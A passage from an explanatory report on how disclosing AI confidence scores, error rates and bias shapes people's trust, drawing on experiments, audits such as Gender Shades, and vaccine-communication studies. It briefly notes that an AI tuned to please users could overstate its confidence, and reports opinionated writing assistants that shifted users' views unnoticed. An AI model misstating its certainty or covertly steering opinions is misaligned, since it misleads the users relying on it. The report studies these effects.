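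The ratings themselves are a better guide to what influenced people. The set of cases explained about 6% of the variation in trust and the introduction about 5%, so both had a similarly small influence. Ventura and colleagues also found no sign that people became better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is to be expected because participants never learned which predictions were right.

Participants also barely distinguished between trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. Their ratings of trust had a correlation of 0.93 with their ratings of trustworthiness and 0.87 with their estimates of accuracy, where 1 is the maximum. When lay people rate their trust in a single prediction, they may mostly be guessing whether it is right.

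### Why a score on each answer can help

A confidence score is an estimate, usually by the AI system itself, of how likely a particular answer is to be right. It can improve a person's resolution because it differs from one answer to the next. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 50 of a kind it gets right 98% of the time and 50 of a kind it gets right 70% of the time. On average, 16 answers will be wrong. A user has time to check 50. If a general warning prompts her to check 50 at random, she will find about 8 errors. If a score shows her which 50 are riskier, she will find about 15.

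This works only if the scores are informative. Engineers test scores by sorting answers into groups with similar confidence and comparing each group's average score with the share of its answers that are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Confidence scores with a low ECE closely match how often the answers are right, but they may not help users choose which answers to check. A program that is right 70% of the time and shows "70%" beside every answer has an ECE of zero, yet users can't tell from its scores which answers are more likely to be wrong.

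Many image classifiers give unfamiliar images confidence scores that are far too high. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, explain that a conventional classifier treats every image as belonging to one of the categories in its training data. If its only categories are cats and dogs, it may label a squirrel "cat" with high confidence. Newer classifiers can detect that an image is unlike their training data and give it a low score, so that a person knows to check it.

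People respond to confidence scores. In an early experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), participants were more willing to trust a model's advice when its confidence was above 80%, and more sceptical when it was below 60%. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such studies assumed the scores were accurate.

Accurate flags don't guarantee good decisions either. Harris and colleagues asked 130 people to correct a simulated classifier's labels, with 18 seconds for each grid of 15 pictures. Each grid had five errors, all marked with a yellow border for low confidence. For some participants, the errors were mislabeled cats and dogs. For others, they were squirrels and similar animals, which participants knew the model could not classify. The second group thought they understood the model better and made their corrections faster, but they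 corrected fewer errors, although the researchers had expected them to do better. These participants may have sacrificed care for speed, but the experiment doesn't establish why they did worse.

### When the scores are wrong

Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, and whether telling people about the mismatch helps. Their 252 participants looked at photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco and guessed the city. They then saw an AI's guess and its confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%.

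Half of the participants learned beforehand whether the AI was underconfident, accurate or overconfident, and saw the right answers during ten practice photographs. The other half did the same practice without any of this help. Everyone then judged 30 more photographs without feedback:

| AI's average confidence | Switched to AI's answer, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Switched to AI's answer, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
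|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

The columns for switching show how often participants adopted the AI's answer when they had disagreed with it. Without help, people trusted the scores as stated. Those with the overconfident AI switched too often, and only 26% of them realised it was overconfident. Those with the underconfident AI switched too rarely.

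With the disclosure, 74% of participants recognised that the AI was overconfident. But they then switched to its answer only 46% of the time, compared with 59% for the AI with accurate scores, though both AIs were equally good at recognising cities. They had gone from overtrust to undertrust, and their accuracy improved hardly more than that of people who got no disclosure. Disclosing underconfidence didn't help much either, even though it meant the AI's answers were more reliable than its scores implied.

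The overconfident AI's scores were about 10 points too high throughout, but they ranked the photographs correctly. Its average confidence was about 90% on a set where it was right 80% of the time, 80% where it was right 70% of the time, and 70% where it was right 60% of the time. Participants could have subtracted 10 points from each score and had the same information as the accurate AI's users. Instead, they seem to have decided that an AI that misjudged its own ability must also be bad at the task. They rated their trust in its predictions at 4.42, compared with 5.01 for the accurate AI.

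A company that knows its system's confidence scores are too high should therefore correct them before anyone sees them, if it can. Telling users about the fault leaves them to correct the scores themselves, and the participants in Li and colleagues' study did this badly. The company could still disclose that it had adjusted the scores, for anyone who wanted to audit them.

Fregosi and colleagues studied a worse fault, in which wrong answers came with high confidence and right ones with low confidence. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's advice labeled high, medium or low confidence, and answered again. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had answered about 26% correctly.

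Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label fitted the advice, but by only 2 points when it didn't. Misleading labels did harm mainly by making people reject good advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured this with a score that is above 1 when people with a wrong answer kept it more often than they changed it to the AI's right one. The score was 0.54 when the AI was confident in its right answer and 6.29 when it was not.

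The comparison between 20 points and 2 exaggerates what accurate scores can do. Fregosi and colleagues counted a label as calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, so the calibrated labels always pointed people in the right direction. Real scores can't do that, because even a calibrated AI is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. The two conditions also used different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

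The experiment is better evidence of how readily people follow a label. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way on 8, which is little better than chance. Participants followed the labels even though nobody had told them how accurate they were. They also rated confident advice as more useful than unconfident advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), so a company that tuned its AI to please users could easily end up making it sound too sure.

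Some researchers think slightly exaggerating an AI's confidence might be beneficial. Fregosi and colleagues cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in which making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's decisions. This could happen if people give good advice too little weight, since an inflated score would compensate. Li and colleagues suggest it works when the AI is far better than its users, because then almost any extra reliance helps. But the method depends on users not knowing about the exaggeration, and Li and colleagues' participants relied on the AI too little once they knew.

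### Doubt in a language model's answers

A chatbot's answer can be fluent and assured whether or not the model has good grounds for it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and others, 2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's confidence in the models' answers. Blanchard and colleagues report that the study found a systematic gap between the two. When the researchers changed the wording of the models' explanations to reflect the internal confidence, the gap narrowed, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That improvement is the important result, because a general warning could also have narrowed the gap just by making people less confident in everything.

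Developers can show such doubt by having the model use phrases like "I'm not sure, but" or by highlighting the least certain words in its answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments on both methods, in which some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on models appropriately and others didn't. Fregosi and colleagues note that some researchers have treated a confidence score of 75% as high and others as medium, and ordinary users probably disagree at least as much.

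Developers can also make an answer easier to check. Blanchard and colleagues report that, in the experiment described in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people rely more on a model whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they were given links to sources or when an explanation was visibly inconsistent. An explanation can make an answer feel complete. A source gives the reader a way to check it, but helps only if the reader opens it and it supports the claim. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they only weakly support an answer.

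### Less reliance without better judgement

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared three ways to prevent overreliance on language models in an experiment with 400 people. Blanchard and colleagues call it the most direct evidence so far on the effect of warnings. Participants received a model's advice while answering logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimating quantities in pictures. Some saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that only implied an answer, which they had to work out. Each method reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but none generally improved appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after making poor decisions about when to follow the advice.

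An example shows how overreliance can fall while decisions get worse. Suppose a model gives 100 pieces of advice, of which 70 are right. At first a user accepts 87 of them. One disclosure makes her doubtful in general, and another makes her doubtful about the riskier answers. Both lead her to accept 67:

| | No disclosure | General doubt | Specific doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 70) | 63 | 49 | 61 |
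| Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Overreliance rate | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Underreliance rate | 10% | 30% | 13% |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 69 | 61 | 85 |

General doubt lowers the user's trust in all the advice without making her better at telling right advice from wrong. Before the disclosure, she accepted right advice 10 percentage points more often than wrong advice, and the difference is the same afterwards. She now makes eight fewer good decisions. A researcher who measured only the overreliance rate would still call the disclosure a success, because that rate falls from 80% to 60%. Her reliance also looks calibrated on average, since she accepts 67% of the advice and the model's accuracy is 70%.

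Lowering trust in this way can still be worthwhile if errors are dangerous enough. In the example, general doubt leads her to reject 6 more pieces of wrong advice and 14 more pieces of right advice. This does more good than harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That might well be true for a patient asking a chatbot which drugs are safe to take together, since a needless rejection may lead only to a call to a pharmacist. For someone using it to draft routine emails, the extra doubt would mostly waste time.

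## What happens when people are told a system is biased

Bias is error with a pattern, so telling people about it could give them specific doubt instead of general doubt.

Random errors partly cancel when someone combines many answers. If a property website's valuations are too high or too low by chance, the average over a thousand houses will be about right. If every valuation is $5,000 too low, so is the average. A seller who sees only her own valuation can't tell whether its error is random or shared by all the valuations.

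### An average that fits nobody

Suppose an AI system is right 98% of the time for five-sixths of the public and 80% of the time for the rest. Its overall accuracy is 95%:

(5/6 × 98%) + (1/6 × 80%) = 95%

If 600 people each get one answer, and the system makes 10 errors among the 500 people in the larger group and 20 among the 100 in the smaller one, it is right 98% of the time for the larger group, 80% for the smaller group, and 95% overall. If everyone trusts the system at 95%, the public as a whole looks calibrated, but people in the larger group trust it 3 points too little and people in the smaller group trust it 15 points too much.

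Publishing both figures should raise trust among the larger group and lower it among the smaller one. If it works perfectly, average trust stays at 95%, because a 3-point rise among five-sixths of people offsets a 15-point fall among the rest.

Now suppose the company says only that its system may be biased, and everyone's trust falls to 90%. The smaller group still trusts the system 10 points too much, and the larger group now trusts it 8 points too little. The average gap between trust and accuracy grows from 5 points to more than 8.

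People will rarely discover such a bias on their own. Someone in the smaller group who uses the system ten times, and learns the right answer every time, has a 38% chance of seeing no more than one error, which would be a normal result for a system that was right 95% of the time. Somebody has to pool many people's results and sort them by group to find the bias. Even then, people can use the figures only if they know which group they belong to. Patients know their age, for example, but probably don't know which model of scanner the hospital used.

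A slant in a chatbot's opinions can be harder still to detect. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking facts can expose a fabrication but not a bias. A chatbot could describe a new tax using only true statements and mention mostly its costs. Exler and colleagues scored language models with the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares a voter's views with the parties' positions. Larger models leaned further left, and the models' views also changed with the language of the questions. A single figure for a model's slant can therefore mislead some of the model's users, just as average accuracy can.

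### Biased diagnostic aids

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians could recognise a biased AI from its explanations, in a trial that *JAMA* published in 2023. The Hospitalist describes the design. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the participants, 226 saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

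pslhub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard AI with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations didn't prevent the harm. Yet the explanations contained evidence of the bias, since they showed the AI using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

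The clinicians had to infer that the feature was irrelevant, and then that they should doubt the AI's predictions for similar patients. A plain statement that the program was unreliable for patients over 80 would have made both inferences unnecessary. The trial didn't test such a statement, so it shows that explanations are a weak way to disclose bias, but not whether an explicit disclosure would have worked.

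*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested explicit warnings using an invented disease. Participants classified 60 tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 50 samples and the wrong answer for all ten samples of one borderline kind. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

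In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. In the second and third, some read a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. These are the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong:

| Experiment | What participants read | Errors in the first phase | Errors after the AI was off |
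|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI in either phase | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two wordings could easily be chance. The general warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, it made almost no difference while people were using the AI, and they made about eight times as many of these errors as people without it. Once the AI was off, the unwarned group still differed clearly from people who had never used it, but the warned group no longer did. However, the warned and unwarned groups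 didn't differ clearly from each other, so this is weak evidence that the warning helped.

None of the warnings identified the kind of sample to doubt. Not knowing the overall error rate wasn't the main problem either. In the first experiment, participants who were given no error rate estimated it at 22% on average, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate, but they followed the bad advice most often.

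The errors people made after the AI was turned off are another problem for disclosure, because they suggest that people can learn a system's bias and keep it. Vicente and Matute found the same effect in an earlier paper, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. A hospital that discovers a bias after a year of use may need to retrain its staff as well as warn them.

A fairness disclosure can also leave overall reliance almost unchanged. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with an AI's help. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without fairness explanations and 56.6% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their decisions could still have improved, since they may have followed the AI in different cases.

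### Warnings about slanted chatbots

People may not notice a system's bias while it is influencing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (2023), people wrote about social media with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The bias affected both what they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. Most noticed neither the bias nor its influence, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

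Warning people that a system is biased could make them more suspicious of it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a short conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue for the economists' view without deception. Before the conversation, some read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party. A stronger version of this warning added facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

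Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the stronger warning reduced the persuasive effect by 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without a warning and 22% did so after the stronger one. People who read the stronger warning also wrote and argued more. Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell only slightly.

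The warning made people resist a chatbot that was right by economists' standards. The experiment doesn't show whether the warning would also have helped them resist a false claim. Republicans and Democrats were given opposite descriptions of the same model, and it became less persuasive to both. People seem to have responded to the accusation of bias, regardless of which way the model leaned. A political party could therefore discredit an accurate chatbot with the same kind of warning a researcher could use to expose a slanted one.

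The people in this experiment knew the chatbot was arguing with them. Someone who accepts a suggested phrase in an email has no opposing argument to answer, so a warning about a writing assistant may be harder to act on.

### Bias against oneself and against others

Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, asked whether people mind bias that harms somebody else. Their 1,326 participants repeatedly chose between two investment models. One paid men and women equally, while the other paid one gender more and had a higher average return. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everyone, and the biased one 40% to men and 80% to women. Participants invested for themselves or for a client whose gender they didn't know. These are the percentages who chose the fair model:

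| Who chose, and for whom | Bias favoured the chooser's gender | Bias harmed the chooser's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Men, for themselves | 17% | 50% |
| Women, for themselves | 26% | 69% |
| Men, for a client | 35% | 42% |
| Women, for a client | 42% | 58% |

People were much more willing to accept bias that benefited them. Self-interest alone could explain most of this, since the fair model usually paid more to whichever gender the biased model treated badly. The pattern was weaker, but still present, when people chose for a client. The stakes were also hypothetical, because participants received the same payment whatever they chose.

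If people respond this way outside the laboratory, disclosing that a system is biased may do little to reduce its use when the bias harms a minority. In the earlier example, five-sixths of the public would learn that the system was better for them than they had thought. They would be right to trust its answers about themselves more, but could still object to its use on everyone. An employer choosing the system for all its staff would also need the figure for the smaller group.

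Gaba and colleagues also tested a label reading "This robot is unfair to a specific gender", which appeared above charts of the models' returns. Without the label, 38% of participants chose the fair model, and 54% chose it when the label was on the biased model. When the researchers put the label on the fair model instead, only 25% chose that model, although its chart showed that it treated men and women equally. The false label had almost as large an effect as the true one, so whoever attaches such labels needs good evidence and a way to correct mistakes.

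### Less anger at algorithms

People who lose out may be less suspicious of an AI's decision than of a person's. In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao (2024) asked 1,092 people to imagine that their employer had denied them a bonus after a dispute. Participants rated an AI decision-maker as fairer than a human manager. Others who first read that AI can learn human biases from past decisions did not rate the AI as clearly fairer than the manager.

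Choi and Chao overstate their result when they conclude that the reminder removed the AI's advantage. By their coefficients, the AI was rated 0.14 points above the average for the three groups, the AI with the reminder 0.01 above it and the manager 0.15 below. The reminder may have closed a little under half of the gap between the AI and the manager, but the difference between the AI's ratings with and without the reminder could be due to chance.

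Even proven discrimination may provoke less anger when an algorithm is responsible than when a person is. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they thought a machine had no prejudiced motive. They were angrier if they learned that male programmers at a company known for sexism had built it.

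This could make disclosure safer for companies and less useful to the people harmed. Bigman and colleagues found that people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable for an algorithm's discrimination, and gave the company less credit when an algorithm reduced inequality. Companies therefore have less to gain from fixing a bias. Bigman and colleagues warn that weaker outrage could undermine collective action against discrimination.

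The result may depend on how people picture the algorithm. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four later studies with 1,252 participants, who thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival laboratories. In either case, outrage is a poor measure of calibration, because a person can be furious about a hiring program and still overestimate its accuracy.

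### Audits that change the system

A public audit can improve calibration without changing anyone's trust, if it leads the maker to fix the system. In the earlier example, people in the smaller group trusted the system at 95% when it was right for them only 80% of the time. If the maker raises the system's accuracy for this group to 95%, the group's trust will match it even if they never hear of the audit.

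The best-known case began with *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified gender in photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

All three companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM and from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast suggests public naming helped, though the companies might have differed for other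 reasons. The retest used the same photographs as the first audit, so the three companies' gains on other faces may have been smaller.

Some companies later withdrew or restricted their products. In June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon suspended police use of its system. Both acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most part of the reason. In 2022, Microsoft said it would retire features that inferred gender and age from faces.

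Audits can work where warnings to individual users fail, because a few engineers have to act on the finding instead of millions of users. They can also catch biases that no single user could detect. Choi and Chao recommend that companies audit their decision-making systems regularly and share the results with employees and the public.

A successful repair makes the original disclosure out of date. Someone who remembered only that Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women would have seriously undertrusted the version that Raji and Buolamwini tested a year later. The company would need to publish the new error rate as prominently as the auditors published the old one, and say which version each figure applied to.

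## How an admitted failure affects other systems and the organisation that admits it

A disclosure about one system can change how much people trust other systems and the organisation that made the disclosure. Either change can leave their trust poorly calibrated, even if every fact they read was true. The 2018 audit of facial-analysis programs, for example, left out Amazon and Kairos. A reader who began to doubt those companies' programs as well had no direct evidence against them, but the follow-up a year later showed that the doubt was justified. Another reader might have begun to doubt programs that read scans or calculate taxes, with far less reason.

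### From one algorithm to another

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested whether people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 people in total. In the first, 205 people read a news story about Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy who received 56 hours of home care a week from a disability programme in Arkansas. In 2016, an algorithm recalculated her needs and cut her care to 32 hours without explanation. Some participants read this, and others read that a person had made the cut.

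Participants then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job for Kentucky would get disability benefits wrong. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for algorithms and 4.84 for people. Longoni and colleagues call this tendency to generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's "algorithmic transference". The effect is modest. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60% of the time.

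The gap reappeared with other benefits and other kinds of participant. These are the average ratings in six of the studies:

| Failure in the story, and who read it | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disability care, general sample | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments, sample matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Fraud checks, people with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
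| Unemployment benefits, general sample | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| Unemployment benefits, nothing said about how systems differ | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| Unemployment benefits, readers learn that systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm or person decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| Disability benefits, algorithm advises a person who decides | 4.30 | – |

Knowing about AI made little difference. Participants with a background in technology showed about the same gap as everyone else. In the first of the unemployment studies, 502 people took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those with high scores generalised as much as those with low ones. This is not very surprising, since someone can know how algorithms work in general without knowing who built Kentucky's.

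Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by people's tendency to see outsiders as more alike than members of their own group, which psychologists have found in many settings. Participants rated the algorithms that do this kind of work as more similar to one another than the people who do it (5.60 versus 4.46), and perceived similarity statistically accounted for about 70% of the gap in expected failure. But participants rated similarity just after predicting a failure, so some may have been justifying their prediction.

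Another, simpler explanation is that a clerk who miscalculates may have had a bad day, whereas an algorithm's mistake suggests a lasting fault that other algorithms could share. Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking about causes. But they asked why the algorithm or person had carried out the task, for example for its own sake or for some outside reason, and not why the task had gone wrong, so the answers don't show whether this explanation is right.

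A bigger weakness is that the studies compared one failure with another and had no control group that rated algorithms and people without first reading about a failure. If participants already thought algorithms were worse at calculating benefits, some of the gap would have existed before they read a news story.

The best answer to this objection comes from the study in which some participants read that states use different contractors, whose algorithms "share very few similarities". Their expectation that another algorithm would fail dropped from 5.28 to 4.64, no longer clearly different from the rating for a person. If participants had held a general belief that algorithms are bad at the job, hearing that the algorithms differ shouldn't have changed their expectation much.

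Human oversight had a similar effect. Expected failure was 4.30 when the second state's algorithm only advised a person who made the final decision, and 5.39 when it decided alone. Participants had some reason to be reassured, because the algorithm that failed in the story had no overseer. But they read nothing about how often the overseer would catch a mistake. The clinicians in the *JAMA* trial were also overseers, and a biased diagnostic aid still made them less accurate. If an agency mentions human oversight without evidence that it works, people who doubted its algorithm too much could come to trust the algorithm too much.

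### People who might not apply

Few people can choose whether an algorithm or a clerk calculates their benefits, but they can decide not to apply. Longoni and colleagues asked three further groups how likely they would be to apply if they needed help and their own state used the kind of decision-maker that had failed in the story. In each group, people were less willing to apply when an algorithm had failed than when a person had. On a scale where 7 meant unlikely to apply (or, for complaints, definitely not submitting one), the algorithm and the person averaged 3.15 and 2.63 for disability benefits, 3.97 and 2.93 for cash assistance to families, and 4.36 and 3.56 for help with consumer complaints.

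Expected failure accounted for only 24% to 30% of these differences. The rest may come from a reluctance to let an algorithm decide, which participants might have felt even without hearing of any failure. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that news of failures makes people expect more failures than that it keeps them from applying.

People can be wrong to avoid a system even when their distrust of it is accurate. Suppose a family is entitled to $3,000, and the agency's algorithm wrongly rejects 40% of valid claims. It also falsely accuses 1% of applicants of fraud, which costs each of them $10,000. On average, applying is still worth $1,700 (0.6 × $3,000 − 0.01 × $10,000). Applying would not be worthwhile if the algorithm falsely accused more than 18% of applicants.

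Applicants do risk being falsely accused, though. One of the news stories that Longoni and colleagues used was about a Michigan couple whom the state's automated system had wrongly accused. The state fined them $10,000 and seized their tax returns for three years, and they filed for bankruptcy before it reversed the charges and repaid $6,000. A family deciding whether to apply needs to know how often that happens, and they can't learn this from a report that most calculations were wrong.

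### When doubt should spread

Longoni and colleagues suspect that people generalise too much, because American agencies either hire different contractors or build their own systems. That argument is weaker for many newer chatbots and assistants. Companies often build them on a language model from one of a few developers, so two products with different names may share the same faults.

A simple formula shows how far doubt should spread:

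expected error rate of the other product = s × e + (1 − s) × b

After a failure is found in one product, the error rate a person should expect from another is se + (1 − s)b, where s is the probability that the other product has the same fault, e is the error rate found in the product that failed, and b is the error rate the person would otherwise expect. Suppose an audit finds that one hospital's program misses 20% of bleeds, and a patient at another hospital had assumed that such programs miss 5%. If there is a 10% chance that her hospital's program has the same fault, she should expect it to miss 6.5%, and if the chance is 80%, she should expect 17%. Even if the programs have nothing in common, she might raise her estimate a little, because she now knows that a hospital can buy a program this bad.

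When one hospital reports errors with an AI model, other hospitals that use the model may not have the same problem. If the errors came from a slow network that attached scans to the wrong patients, a hospital with a better network has little to worry about. If they came from a lack of children's scans in the model's training data, every hospital that uses the model should worry.

People can also generalise too little. Suppose a doctor runs each scan through two programs, each of which misses 5% of bleeds. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same bleed only once in 400. But if both run on the same model and make the same errors, they will both miss one bleed in 20, and the second program will make the doctor more confident without catching any more bleeds. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer with another may be making this mistake.

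Longoni and colleagues describe a case in which it would help to know whether companies share an algorithm. The American retailer Best Buy hired a firm called The Retail Equation, whose algorithm scored shoppers and limited the goods they could return. It wrongly banned many customers from returning products, and the resulting class-action lawsuit also named other companies that had automated their refund policies. Customers of those companies had good reason to worry if the same algorithm scored them, and much less if it didn't.

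A useful disclosure would therefore identify the model, its version and the part that failed, and list other products that contain that part. A company that only says its system is different may calm people without informing them. In the transference study, one short statement removed the gap, and it would presumably have worked as well if it had been false.

### The organisation behind the system

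People seem to blame an organisation less when an algorithm causes harm than when an employee does. Longoni and colleagues cite research by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi in which people reacted less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a person's. They also cite studies in which people found harm to pedestrians more permissible when a driverless car caused it. Bigman and colleagues similarly found that people were less outraged by discrimination when it came from an algorithm.

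But people can blame an organisation less for an algorithm's failure and still have less confidence in the next organisation that uses one. In another of the transference studies, 200 people read that either an algorithm or a person had failed while monitoring child abuse for a county police department. They then rated how much they would trust Rhode Island police if that department used an algorithm, or a person, for the job. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department with the algorithm and 4.02 for the one with the person. The study had no comparison group that read about no failure, so it's unclear how much of this large gap came from the story and how much from a dislike of algorithms in police work.

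Learning about the risks of AI can also reduce trust in the government that uses it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed people in Britain descriptions of AI in tax administration, welfare and bail decisions. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government, though they reduced people's sense of control. Trust and perceived control both dropped sharply when the descriptions stressed that officials could not assess the AI's decisions, that citizens could not challenge them, or that the government could not easily stop using the AI.

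In that experiment, people read descriptions written by researchers, so the government could not gain trust by being candid. The drop therefore measures the effect of the bad news alone. Experiments on vaccines and official statistics give a better idea of how much trust candour might gain.

### Candour about vaccines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some researchers urged health authorities to be completely open about vaccines, even if this discouraged some people from having one. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this advice with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021). Some read vague, reassuring messages, and others read specific information about a vaccine's good or bad features. Openness about bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in health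 authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

People in these experiments evidently judged a product separately from those who described it. This is encouraging for disclosure because it suggests that people who admire a hospital's honesty won't automatically assume that its scan program is accurate.

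Whether the lower acceptance was a mistake depends on what people believed before. Someone who thought the vaccine had no side effects had reason to become more hesitant, but she should still have accepted it if its benefits far outweighed its risks. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen describes this hesitancy as "reason-based", meaning that health authorities can still answer it with arguments. It is harder for them to persuade someone who suspects a cover-up.

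The health authorities had not made the vaccines. A hospital that bought its scan program from a vendor is in a similar position, and could plausibly gain trust by publishing the program's errors. The vendor is more like a vaccine manufacturer. When it admits a failure, it is admitting its own fault, so patients who credit its honesty may also hold the failure against it.

Candour can also fail to earn trust if it exaggerates doubt. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its information on vaccines and autism from saying there was no link to saying that a link could not be ruled out. LISAvienna reports that psychologists led by the University of Vienna tested the change with 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get vaccinated. They also trusted the agency less, according to the University of Copenhagen's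 *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

These results are compatible with those of Petersen and colleagues, because the new text raised more doubt than the evidence justified and did not describe a real drawback. Readers may also have trusted the agency less because it seemed to have changed its mind. For AI, the closest parallel is perhaps a developer that warns of every conceivable failure without saying which ones have happened or how often. The lead researcher, Robert Böhm, advises organisations to present any doubt in the context of all the research and to say clearly what people should do.

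A balanced message doesn't have to reduce trust. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a randomised trial from April 2021, in which British adults rated two messages about COVID-19 vaccines, one written to persuade them and one that presented the evidence on both sides. People found the balanced message no less trustworthy overall, and those with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. A second study, on nuclear power, gave similar results. If this holds for AI, an even-handed record of successes and failures might most reassure people who already distrust a system.

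### Ranges and vague doubts

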